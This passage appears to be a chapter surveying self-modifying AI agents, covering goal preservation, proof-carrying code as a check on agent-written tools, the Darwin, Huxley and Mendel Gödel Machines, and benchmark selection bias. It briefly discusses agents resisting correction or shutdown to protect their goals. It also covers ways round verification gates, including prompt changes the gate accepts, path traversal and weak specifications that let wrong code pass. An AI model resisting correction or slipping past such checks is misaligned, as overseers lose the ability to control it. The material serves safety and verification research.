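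### Would a rational agent rewrite its own goals?

An agent's ability to prove things about a successor doesn't determine what kind of successor it would choose. Stephen Omohundro argued that a rational agent would keep its goals, because a future version that pursues the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues examined this argument formally in 2016. At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy that will choose its next action.

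Earlier work concludes that a perfectly rational agent preserves its goals if it foresees the effects of self-modification and judges possible futures by its present utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) restates this result in terms of performance. If such an agent later returned to its original policy, its expected utility would stay the same, so self-modification has not made its behaviour worse.

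The result assumes that neither the environment nor the utility function rewards self-modification directly. Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption by rewarding the agent for undergoing a self-modifying operation. An agent that values only happiness is still following its original goal when it accepts the operation.

Preserving an agent's goals is good for its designers only if the goals are right. An agent that protects its utility function may resist people who try to correct it. Demski and colleagues therefore also study when an AI system would trust humans enough to let them modify it or shut it down.

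Everitt's agent always takes the best action, which no real system does. Tětek and colleagues studied an agent whose decisions may cost it up to a small amount $\epsilon$ of expected utility. The agent also discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction $\gamma$ as much. They found that after $t-1$ steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

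$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the agent can expect at most 10 from any point on. The possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows to about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, so the agent may have lost everything it could still achieve. The loss grows because the first version discounts later damage. A total failure 66 steps away lowers its expected reward by less than 0.01, so it may choose a successor that will fail.

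An agent that makes errors of the same size but can't modify itself stays within $\epsilon$ of the best result in every situation. A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong information is also much safer than the self-modifying agent in the example. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 however long it runs. It may pursue a slightly wrong goal forever, but it won't choose a successor that is worse by its own standards.

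These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. Their model gives the agent unlimited power to modify itself and leaves out human correction, which could interrupt the decline. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a nearly rational agent will reliably preserve its goals, because a small error in choosing a successor can affect everything that successor does.

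## Proof-carrying code and certificates for limited safety properties

To prove that a rewrite is useful, a machine has to reason about its environment and everything it will do afterwards. Proving that one tool never reads outside one array is much easier, because the proof only has to cover that tool's code. In the 1990s, researchers worked out how to use such limited proofs for programs that install their own code in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Faulty code there can damage everything else on the computer, so the kernel needs good evidence that the code is safe before accepting it.

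Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The producer sends the code with a proof that the code obeys a safety rule. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed. The proof is a certificate, meaning evidence that a small independent checker can verify.

### How the kernel checks code it doesn't trust

The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy with three parts. A precondition states what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code, such as the address and length of the data it passes. A set of axioms and inference rules determines what counts as a proof. A verification-condition generator reads the code and computes a formula, the verification condition, that must be true for the code to be safe.

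The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. From the condition that must hold after an instruction, it computes the condition that must hold before it. In simplified form, the rules are:

| Instruction | Condition before it |
|---|---|
| `x = e` | The condition after it, with `e` in place of `x` |
| Read or write at an address | The policy permits this access, and the condition after it holds for the new contents |
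| Branch on a test | If the test is true, the condition for one branch; if it is false, the condition for the other |
| Return | Whatever the policy requires at the end, which is often nothing |

Working backwards through a loop would never end, so the producer also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. The verification condition then includes the further claims that the invariant holds on the first pass and that each pass preserves it.

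The producer can search for a proof by any method. The kernel recomputes the verification condition from the code it received, then checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula. As Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the kernel has to trust only its own checker and the soundness of its own policy. A faulty proof will fail the check, whether it results from malice, carelessness or bugs in the producer's proving software. A false loop invariant doesn't help a dishonest producer either, because it makes the verification condition false. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it shows only who made the code, and even trusted people make mistakes.

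Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it stops. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
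|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones under the standard interpreter, which checks each memory access at run time. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on the measured network.

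A simple theorem prover generated most of these proofs in 5 to 10 seconds, but the filters contain no loops. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to automating such proofs. The code and proof together still took only 1,610 bytes, and checking the proof took only 3.6 milliseconds.

### A certificate for a file tool

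The same method works for a tool that an agent writes for itself, such as the optional line range that the Darwin Gödel Machine added to its file tool. An agent might propose the version below, where `lines` is an array holding the `n` lines of a file. The host is the fixed program that decides whether to install the tool, and its policy allows reading `lines[i]` only if $0 \le i < n$.

```
view(lines, n, start, end):
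    if start < 1 or end > n:  return an error
    i = start - 1
    while i < end:
        show lines[i]
        i = i + 1
```

(The tool subtracts 1 because people number lines from 1 and the array starts at 0.) The agent supplies the loop invariant "$0 \le i$ and $end \le n$". The generator goes through the loop body from the bottom. The invariant must hold after `i = i + 1`, so before that line we need $0 \le i+1$ and $end \le n$. The read adds the requirement $0 \le i < n$. Since the body runs only when $i < end$, the condition for the loop is

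$$(0 \le i \,\wedge\, end \le n \,\wedge\, i < end) \;\Rightarrow\; (0 \le i < n \,\wedge\, 0 \le i+1 \,\wedge\, end \le n).$$

This is true because $i < end$ and $end \le n$ together give $i < n$, and the other parts are immediate. For the first pass, we also need

$$(start \ge 1 \,\wedge\, end \le n) \;\Rightarrow\; (0 \le start - 1 \,\wedge\, end \le n),$$

which is true as well. Both formulas hold for all integers, and this matters because the language model inside the agent chooses `start` and `end`. The proof covers every choice it could make, so nobody has to predict the model's behaviour.

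Without the `if` line, the second formula would lose its left-hand side and become false, for example when `start` is 0. The tool would then read `lines[-1]`, which in Python is the last line of the file and in C is whatever is next to the array in memory. Necula and Lee mention that a producer who can't prove that code is safe can insert a check like this `if` line, which makes the proof easier but slows the code because it runs each time.

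Suppose someone changes `i < end` to `i <= end` after the agent has written the proof. The host computes the verification condition from the altered code and gets a different formula, so the old proof fails. No new proof is possible either, because in a file of 10 lines with `end` set to 10, the loop reaches $i = 10$ and reads an eleventh line that doesn't exist.

Other alterations pass the check. If someone replaces `start - 1` with `start`, the tool skips the first line the user wanted. The old proof no longer fits, but a new one is easy to write, because $start \ge 1$ implies $0 \le start$. If someone changes only the text of the error message, the verification condition stays the same, so the old proof remains valid. Both altered tools still read only within the array, so Necula and Lee are right, as far as the policy goes, that undetected tampering is harmless. But an agent's language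 model reads the error message, and a misleading one could affect what it does next.

### What the host has to trust

The agent, its language model and its proving software are all outside the trusted base. For the file tool, the trusted base consists of:

- the verification-condition generator, which might omit the condition for some kind of read
- the axioms and inference rules, since one false axiom could make an unsafe tool provable
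- the proof checker, which took Necula and Lee about five pages of C
- the precondition, here that `n` really is the number of lines
- the loader, which has to run exactly the code that the checker examined
- the interpreter and hardware, which have to behave as the generator's rules assume.

The set of axioms can grow over time. Necula and Lee's prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. Someone has to make sure each added axiom is correct.

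A certificate also doesn't protect against effects that the machine model leaves out. Necula and Lee ignored the processor's cache, timing and interrupts because a complete model would be extremely complex and hard to trust. Their proofs therefore can't rule out side channels, through which code reveals secret data, for example by how long it takes to run.

An incomplete policy is probably a more common problem. Suppose the file tool may write only inside the folder `/project`, and the policy expresses this as "the path begins with `/project/`". The path `/project/../secrets` meets this condition, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. The policy has to refer to the actual location after the operating system has resolved the dots and followed any links. Even then, another program could change a link between the check and the write, so either the precondition would have to exclude this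 or the operating system would have to check and write in one step.

### Language models as proof writers

Finding proofs and loop invariants was the hard part in 1996, and language models have recently become good at it. Most tests of this ability use Dafny, Verus or Lean. In Dafny and Verus, which works on Rust code, the programmer writes a specification and hints such as loop invariants, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the programmer directs the proof step by step. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, covers all three.

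Results in 2025 depended heavily on how much the model had to write. DafnyBench gives the model a Dafny program and specification with some of the hints missing. The best single model solved about 89% of these tasks in a re-evaluation for *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). CLEVER, a 2025 Lean benchmark, also requires the model to write the specification and prove it equivalent to a reference version. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes success rates on CLEVER as very low even for the strongest models.

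*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested code, specification and proof writing, separately and together, on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of them and a correct specification for 57.16%. Given the correct code and specification, it wrote a successful Verus proof for 13.82%. It produced all three itself for 6.76%. Feedback from Verus's error messages helped a great deal. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% after up to ten rounds of repair.

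A few months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for every problem. They translated the code and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the repository. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The agents could run Lean freely and submit up to 40 versions of each proof, but 71% of the proofs passed at the first official check. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while the newer Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

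Serbanuta and colleagues developed the verifier they were testing, and their result isn't directly comparable with the single-attempt scores. They therefore also ran the original Verus task with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, allowing ten attempts each. Opus 5.5 proved 49, but only 18 on the first attempt. The published Verus proofs may have been in its training data, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

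The Lean proofs fit the original idea of proof-carrying code better than Verus results do, because anyone can recheck them with Lean's small kernel. A pass from Verus is a solver's result, which nobody can check without running Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues also guarded against altered theorems and extra axioms, as Trivet does. But human experts had already reviewed the specifications behind these theorems, and the researchers don't yet know how much of the result carries over to their customers' code, where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

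### When the specification is too weak

A verifier compares code with a specification, so it can't detect that the specification leaves out something the user wanted. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies that specification.

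Other gaps are easier to overlook. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that two numbers share no common factor above 1, but it required only that they not both be even, which wrongly allows 3 and 6. Human review can miss gaps too. Xie and colleagues tested the specifications in their benchmark against deliberately wrong outputs and found that 60 were incomplete. One, for a program that finds the first and last positions of a value in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

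Vempaty and colleagues also showed that a high verification rate does not necessarily mean that most programs are correct. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On a standard set of coding tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs terminate, but not that their answers were right. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following instructions.

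Their own system always writes a specification and requires the code's postcondition to refer to it. Even so, 11.48% of its fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, but errors in the translation or tests could also have contributed.

Most weak specifications seem to be mistakes rather than attempts to cheat. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small model trained to write verified Dafny. The specification was too weak in 60 of them, the proof failed in 51, and the specification was trivial in only 4. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) notes that a model that writes the specification after seeing the code may copy a bug from the code into the specification, and the faulty program then passes.

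Several tools look for such gaps. *AxDafny* (2026) rejects missing and trivially true postconditions. In claimcheck, a language model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, so the requirement can't influence the description. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it but give different outputs for the same valid input. Such a pair is a certificate of weakness, since anyone can verify both programs and run them. If no such pair exists, the specification is strong, but it may still describe the wrong task.

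By this definition, the rule for the file tool is extremely weak, because countless different tools read only within an array. That is acceptable for a safety rule, which only has to exclude a particular kind of harm. A fixed rule is also practical for self-modifying systems, because people can write it once, examine it carefully and apply it to every later version. Proving that each new tool does its job requires a new specification each time, and if the agent writes that too, one mistake can affect both the code and the specification.

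### Using proofs to control an agent's changes

Several proposals apply these ideas to agents. *L3M* (2026), which cites Necula's work, presents a verifiable scaffold for agents that extend and improve themselves. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) aims to prove, before a skill is used, that it can't exceed its declared permissions. An ordinary policy engine blocks forbidden requests as they arrive but doesn't guarantee this in advance.

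In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes its code in a version of Scala 3 that tracks access rights. The compiler's type checker rejects any program that tries to use a right it wasn't given, so the agent doesn't have to write a proof. There was no significant loss in performance on two benchmarks. This is probably the most practical of these approaches for now, though it only covers rules that the language's types can express.

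*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the check to individual calls. With each call, the agent must supply a proof that the call preserves a stated constraint. If the agent can't find a proof, it may fail to finish its task, but the safety guarantee still holds under the stated assumptions.

A gate (the step that accepts or rejects a change) can also fail because its checks never reject anything. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore adds deliberately broken models to each release, and the checker must reject them. The gate also rechecks every earlier safety rule. This is a sensible defence against empty checks, but the proofs concern a model of the system, so someone still has to show that the running code matches that model.

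A system can also use a proof checker without proving anything about its own changes. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites the code it uses to prove theorems, and a fixed runtime checks each proof with Lean, so the agent can't gain credit for a false proof. Lean doesn't verify the rewritten code, which only has to run and pass some basic tests before evaluation.

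Proofs have an advantage over tests when a system makes many changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that accept or reject changes to a model's parameters. It requires the false-acceptance rates to have a finite sum, however many changes the system makes. A constant error rate above zero can't meet this requirement. If a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes and 500 unsafe changes arrive independently, the chance that it blocks them all is about 0.7%. A proof checker never accepts a change that violates its stated rule, provided everything in the trusted base is correct.

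A certificate can cover everything the language model might pass to a tool, as it did with `start` and `end`, but it can't guarantee that the model will choose well. For example, an agent with a certified file tool can still write a program inside its project folder that deletes other files when a person runs it. The policy also has to cover the shell and any other way the agent can access the disk.

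Changes to prompts are the hardest case for this kind of gate because a new prompt can completely change an agent's behavior without changing its code. The verification condition for file access stays the same, so the gate would accept the new prompt whether it instructs the model to fix failing tests or to ignore them.

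## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that keep what scores better

The effect of a new prompt depends on how a language model responds to it, and observing that response is usually much easier than proving anything about it. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses observed benchmark scores to decide which versions of an agent to build on.

This approach is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it to EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that generated and tested changes to its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to discard the bad ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" automated the discarding by undoing self-modifications that hadn't led to a lasting acceleration in reward. These early systems searched through low-level code or raw network weights, where most random changes are useless, whereas a language model can propose changes that at least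 look sensible.

### One round of the search

The archive starts with one agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a shell tool and the simple file tool described earlier. Each round of the search then has four steps.

**Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with a preference for agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its weight is

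$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all agents. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. Even an agent that solves only 20% has some chance. The formula excludes only agents with a perfect score.

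**Finding something to improve.** In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent's logs, although they describe the parent as doing this itself. o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It then proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. Since o1 has the private tests, it could in principle leak answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues prompt it not to propose anything specific to one task or project, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes.

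**Editing the code.** The parent receives the feature request as an ordinary programming task, except that it has to change its own code. The edited copy becomes the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

**Testing the child.** The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, and all 200 concern Django, Sphinx or Astropy. The system adds every child that compiles and can still edit code to the archive, whatever its score, and discards the rest.

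The selection formula and the archive's rules stay fixed, so the agent can modify itself but not the search that produces it.

### Results of the 2025 experiment

The main run produced one child agent in each of 80 rounds, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. The best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, so the automated search roughly matched careful human design.

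These numbers come from models that newer ones surpassed long ago. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started a similar search with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset before any self-modification. The agent's gain with an unchanged language model is a more lasting result than its absolute scores.

Some of this gain carried over to other models, as the earlier figures for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. But an agent from a second run, on the multi-language benchmark Polyglot, gained only a little over one percentage point with each of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second is weak evidence at best.

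### What the best agent had changed

Six changes separate the best agent from the first one:

1. It checks whether its solution is empty or changes only test files, and tries again if so.
2. It can view selected lines of a file.
3. It can replace one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file.
4. It summarises older messages when a conversation becomes too long for the model.
5. It produces several solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and uses another model call to choose one.
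6. It looks at its earlier solutions and their test results before trying again, and asks for a model's judgement only if the best solutions are tied.

These are all sensible features that a human engineer might have added. After the fifth change, the agent makes three attempts at every task, up from one for the first agent. Part of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation, much as it did in the library-learning systems that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A useful comparison would give the first agent three attempts and the same method of choosing between them.

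The third change also shows how much implementation details can matter. Agents 6 and 24 in the archive both tried to make file editing more precise. Agent 6 kept the `edit` command and added options for changing individual lines or pieces of text, while agent 24 replaced `edit` with `str_replace`. Agent 6 solved 23.3% of its tasks and agent 24 solved 40.5%.

The code suggests some possible reasons. Agent 6's tool rejects a line or text edit that changes the first or last three lines of the file too much, so it would probably reject adding a function at the end. Its text replacement also changes every occurrence of the old text, while `str_replace` stops with an error if there is more than one. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to agent 6, because it started from the original file tool, while agent 24 inherited the option to view selected lines.

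Because the archive keeps many possible parents, the system can retry an idea from another agent after one poor implementation. It can also build on an agent that does worse than its parent, as it did twice in the lineage that led to the best agent.

### Does better coding lead to better self-modification?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with higher scores on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a programming task. If so, each improvement makes the next one easier.

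They tested parts of this idea by removing features of the system:

| Version | Which agent does the editing | Which agent it edits | Best score | Children that can still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The chosen parent | Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed editor | Always the first agent | Any in the archive, by weight | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy choice | The chosen parent | The best agent so far | 39.7% | Not reported |
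| No archive | The latest working agent | Itself | 23.0% | 32.5% |

The fixed-editor version is the most relevant to the assumption, because its editor never improves. It still gained 19 percentage points, compared with the full system's 30, so most of the improvement didn't require agents that get better at editing themselves. The other 11 points are consistent with the assumption, but Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed-editor run also cost only about $10,000, so with an equal budget it could have tried many more changes.

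The share of working children is more direct evidence. In 80 rounds, the full system produced 41 children that could still edit code, while the fixed editor produced 26. Improved agents seem to break their own code less often. But this measures only whether a child works, and an agent could become more careful without getting better at finding useful changes.

The version without an archive also let agents edit themselves, but it produced no more working children than the fixed editor. This also fits the assumption, because those agents had barely improved at coding. The result suggests that self-editing needs a good way of choosing parents before it can build on earlier improvements.

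The same o1 model decides what to improve throughout the run, and the evolving agents only implement its suggestions. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the agents get better at diagnosing why a system fails. That is an important part of self-modification, and a good programmer may still be poor at it.

The assumption is also much less plausible outside programming, where getting better at a task may not help an agent edit code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues treat the earlier design's dependence on this assumption as a central limitation.

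### Earlier self-improving programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, tried a simpler form of self-improvement two years earlier. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with a short program called an improver. It takes a scoring function $u$, a solution $s$ and a language model $L$, asks the model for several better solutions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also take its own code as the solution to improve:

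$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L), \qquad \hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks $D$. GPT-4 wrote new improvers that used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

The main test task was to work out which bits of a string determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. Average performance on new instances rose over one to three rounds when GPT-4 wrote the changes to the program, but fell when two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, wrote them.

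One of the improvers that GPT-4 produced also beat the original on five other tasks. The largest gain was in finding solutions to random logical formulas, where the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. The score for assigning facilities to locations rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

STOP scores an improver on how well it solves other problems, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver with a higher score is not necessarily better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this mismatch by scoring agents on coding tasks that resemble the work of editing an agent.

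*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that changes its own code while running, using "monkey patching" (replacing parts of a program in memory without restarting it). The agent reads its current code and variables, decides whether to change its logic, and evaluates whether any change helped before continuing. Its tests covered reading comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge, so a higher score was little evidence that it had become better at editing code.

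*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent can edit its entire Python codebase, and the best version so far always produces the next one. The ranking of versions gives half its weight to benchmark scores and a quarter each to cost and running time, with a penalty for tasks that time out. This discourages the agent from using unlimited computation to raise its benchmark score.

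Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. Version 12 solved 44% of the tasks, version 13 only 27%, and version 14 reached the peak. The drop at version 13 didn't carry over because the next round started from the best earlier version.

The greedy version in the table above applies this selection rule within the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its lower score suggests that always building on the current best agent can miss useful paths. The two systems' reported scores aren't directly comparable, because they come from different sets of tasks and Robeyns and colleagues also gave their agent access to o3-mini.

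Robeyns and colleagues also found that a better scaffold helps less when the model is already strong. On difficult mathematics and science questions, their first agent averaged 76%, while o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests. Self-modification brought little improvement. They suspect that the extra reasoning steps the agent added to its scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning.

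### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses parents by the record of a whole "clade", which consists of an agent and all its descendants. It does this because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

Suppose agent A solved 30 of 50 tasks and its two children solved 10 of 50 each. Agent B solved 25 of 50, but its two children solved 35 of 50 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A, because A has the higher score and both have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up the results for each clade (an agent and its descendants) and gets 50 of 150 for A and 95 of 150 for B, so it would be much more likely to choose B.

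Liu and colleagues give the exact rule. For each agent, the system draws a random number from

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C),\ \kappa(1+n_f^C)\big),$$

where $n_s^C$ and $n_f^C$ are the numbers of successes and failures in the clade, and $\kappa$ controls how closely the draws cluster around the clade's success rate. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few results produces widely varying numbers, so a new agent still has a chance. The system also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task, which lets it spend more of its tests on promising agents.

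*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem connecting this method to the original Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of each agent's clade could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate this value from the descendants it has created and tested. Finding the true value would require knowing how future agents will perform, which is close to the problem that made the original proofs difficult.

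### Comparing several failures before making a change

The Darwin and Huxley systems normally base each change to an agent on one failed task, which makes it hard to tell a general weakness from an accident. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps Huxley's method of choosing parents but adds two other kinds of evidence. It can show the editor one agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. In the second case, the editor adapts a useful behavior from the stronger agent to fit the weaker agent's code, instead of copying the stronger agent's files.

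Comparing failed tasks might help locate a defect. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on five parts of an agent, and only two of those parts are shared. If one defect caused both failures, it must be in one of the shared parts. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, such comparisons raise the chance of a correct repair if the evidence is sound. In practice, two failures may have different causes, and the language model may draw the wrong lesson from them.

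Liu and colleagues compared the two systems with the same model, starting agent and budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents. On the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley version rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel version to 78.3%, so the Mendel version solved only three more tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the Mendel version reached 93.2% and the Huxley version 77.9%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

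They also tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot against a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent solved 16.7% of the tasks, the Mendel agent 26.7%, and the Huxley agent 13.3%. The Huxley agent had improved considerably on the tasks that guided its search, but it did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro.

### Changing tools in the middle of a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) presents an agent that starts with only shell tools and writes others as it needs them while solving a problem. It doesn't need a long search beforehand. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%.

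This avoids evaluating dozens of complete agents, and the agent can make a tool for the problem it faces. But if it discards the tool afterwards, the change doesn't count as self-improvement in Ren and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't persist. An agent that keeps the tool for later tasks has only one task's experience as evidence that the tool is worth keeping.

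## When a higher benchmark score is evidence of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each working version on dozens of tasks, which gives much better evidence than a single task would. But it also tests dozens of versions and reports the best score, so part of that score is probably luck, even if no agent tries to inflate it.

### Why the best of eighty looks too good

Suppose a system creates 80 agents, each of which would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. Each agent attempts its own random set of 60 tasks. Its score then has a standard error (the typical size of its random deviation from 40%) of

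$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063,$$

or about 6 points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, so the best agent should score about 55%. This looks like an improvement of 15 points, but nothing has improved. If the winner attempts 60 new tasks, its expected score is 40% again.

This is selection bias. Testing every agent on four times as many tasks only halves it, to about 8 points. Testing the winner on new tasks removes it, because those tasks were not used to choose the winner.

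In a real search, the bias is usually smaller because some agents really are better than others, and because they all attempt the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score. In the SWE-bench Verified run, the best candidates attempted 140 more tasks, but their final scores still included the 60 tasks used to select them.

In a real search, unlike in the example, the model that proposes changes sees the tasks an agent failed, so the changes may suit those tasks in particular. Detecting this requires new tasks, because running the same ones again would reveal only lucky answers.

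### What happened on Polyglot

On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent scored 14.0% and its best agent scored 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full benchmark, where the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, almost entirely because the best agent's score fell.

Selection bias would produce this pattern, since nobody had picked the first agent for its score. But the drop of about 7 points is only slightly more than one standard error for a 50-task test, so a single run isn't enough to tell how much of it came from bias. The full benchmark also includes the 50 selection tasks, so the best agent probably scored slightly below 30.7% on the rest.

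Most of the gain survived, and other tests suggest that much of it was general. The best agent from the SWE-bench Verified run evolved without any Polyglot tasks, yet it scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on that benchmark. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all of Polyglot's languages. The evidence that gains transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench Verified is weaker. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, against 20.0% for the initial agent, but two 200-task scores could easily differ that much by chance.

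Adaptation can even cancel a gain completely, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's result on SWE-bench Pro suggests.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

New tasks don't help much if the whole benchmark is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended abandoning the benchmark behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result. Language models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, not counting any faults in the rest.

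Leaked answers distort a comparison between two scaffolds less than they distort an absolute score, because both scaffolds use the same model and can draw on the same memorized answers. A new scaffold could still score higher by making it easier for the model to recall a published fix, which wouldn't help on an unpublished problem. Faulty tests can also skew the search by favouring a version that happens to match details the task didn't specify. Zhang and colleagues included Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it.

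OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and has since audited it as well. Over eight months, leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Better models, leaked answers or both could produce such a rise, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### Searching without scores

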